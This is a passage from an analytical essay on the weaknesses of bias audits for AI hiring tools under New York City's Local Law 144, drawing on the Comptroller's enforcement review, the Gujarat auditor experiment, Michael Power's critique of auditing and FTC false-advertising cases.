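For tools that give scores, the law's reliance on the median can also hide bias. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If 20 of 100 men but only 8 of 100 women score above 90, and the employer interviews only those people, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.4, which the published audit would not include.

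The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports published by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Readers of such a report often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published it.

Even with these weaknesses, 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The figures differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would still include at least one such ratio. The same data could therefore support both an employer's claim that nearly all its results were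 good and a critic's claim that most audits contained a warning sign.

Auditors sometimes drew much firmer conclusions than this data could support. One said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failing result.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching bad audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC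 Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the employers had published the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, its inspectors caught about 6 per cent of them. But the 17 are still only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully. The inspectors did not use their workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available. That makes inexperience a more likely explanation than deliberate leniency.

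The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by posing as members of the public and calling the city's 311 helpline. Of these test calls, 75 per cent never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and most were not reaching it, so it would have seen little evidence either way.

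The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department therefore still relies on complaints, which is the main weakness.

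Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools affect employees. More inspectors could find more bad audits, but they will still have to argue with employers about what "substantially assist" means.

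### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Perhaps the best evidence that an auditor's incentives matter comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

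The researchers left the audit arrangements unchanged for 240 plants. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new arrangement, they reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution. This reduction matters most, because audits could become more honest without improving the air people breathe.

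The researchers changed several things together, so the overall comparison can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed. But even infrequent back-checks may be quite effective. If an agency repeats one audit in five, an auditor who reports too favourably on all ten clients has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of those audits repeated.

A regulator could try something similar for hiring. Employers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign their auditors at random, and a second auditor would repeat some of the work, such as checking the log again or planting a new set of errors. Employers would object that a randomly chosen auditor may not understand their industry, so the regulator should choose only from qualified firms.

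A harder problem is that a hiring audit has no measure as simple as a pollution reading. A large difference between two auditors' readings of the same chimney on similar days suggests that one of them is wrong, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether managers treated applicants with dignity. The Gujarat method would therefore work best for claims that can be checked by counting, such as whether managers opened the files or corrected 80 per cent of planted errors. Gujarat also had a legal limit for pollution, whereas Local Law 144 sets no limit for impact ratios, so even an honest New York audit might change nothing.

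### Power's case against auditing

Michael Power, an accounting professor, offers a more general explanation for disappointing audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power was writing about Britain, where governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People demand audits when they no longer trust an organisation to do its work well.
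2. Auditors often can't observe the quality of that work directly, so they examine the organisation's own systems for controlling it.
3. Organisations respond by producing whatever records the auditors can check.
4. Either the records have little to do with the real work, or the work changes to suit the records.
5. The audit gives outsiders comfort, although nobody has shown that the work has improved.
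6. When something goes badly wrong, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

Much of this applies to AI oversight. A certifier of AI management systems examines controls, and our employer's 10,000 logged clicks have little to do with the real work. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, would fairly describe an audit that tests a random number generator for bias. The response to the Comptroller's review was a promise to check the audits better.

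The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to the fifth step. The factories polluted less when their auditors' incentives changed, so an audit can do more than reassure people. Power's defenders could answer that those auditors measured pollution itself, while most auditors have to rely on paperwork. This is a reason to prefer known-answer tests, which measure something closer to the work of review.

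Another objection is that it is hard to imagine a result that would count against Power's theory, if a lax audit is a ritual and a strict one merely makes an organisation produce better paperwork. The theory also gives little guidance on which audits to keep. The New York studies suggest a useful distinction between published and private audits. The audits in those studies were often poor, but because employers had to publish them, Gerchick and colleagues could find the random test data and the missing applicants. Nobody outside could have proved these flaws if the employers had kept the reports private.

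Power's warning about trust is harder to answer. If managers expect an auditor to second-guess every decision, they may write cautious notes and stop exercising the judgement that the employer promised to protect. It isn't clear that more auditing would fix this. An employer can limit the damage by testing a few important things and leaving the rest of the managers' work alone.

### When a claim proves false

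An auditor can report that a claim is false, but usually can't punish anyone. Whether a regulator will act depends on what the organisation promised and to whom. Local Law 144 sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for violations such as failing to publish an audit, but not for a tool that turns out to be biased. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, and the Comptroller's review later described enforcement as rare.

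Regulators have had more success with false advertising. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool to be 53 per cent accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado settled, and the FTC finalised its order that August. The company paid no fine, but it must have reliable evidence for any claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, and notify customers about the settlement.

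The FTC's case against Workado was fairly easy to prove because the company's claim contained a number. A promise of only "accuracy you can trust" would have been much harder to challenge. Organisations therefore have an incentive to make vague claims, and a regulator or customer may have to insist on precise ones.

A vague promise can still be risky if nobody has tested it. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in another FTC case that became final in early 2025. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. By the same reasoning, a lender should have supporting test results before it tells customers that its staff catch the AI's mistakes.

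Job applicants have weaker protection under these laws because they aren't buying anything. New York City's consumer law, for example, covers deceptive practices in selling, leasing, renting or lending consumer goods or services. It may well apply to a bank's promise to its borrowers, but probably not to a promise on an employer's careers page. In the UK, an employer that misleads applicants about automated decisions could breach data protection law. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for such a breach.

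When our employer learned that managers had left 5,700 red files unopened, it should have corrected its careers page, told those applicants what had happened and offered to read their answers, because a fine would not give them another chance at a job. If everyone accepted, reading the answers would take 475 hours at five minutes each. Some of the vacancies would already be filled, so the employer could offer anyone it had wrongly rejected for those an interview for the next one.
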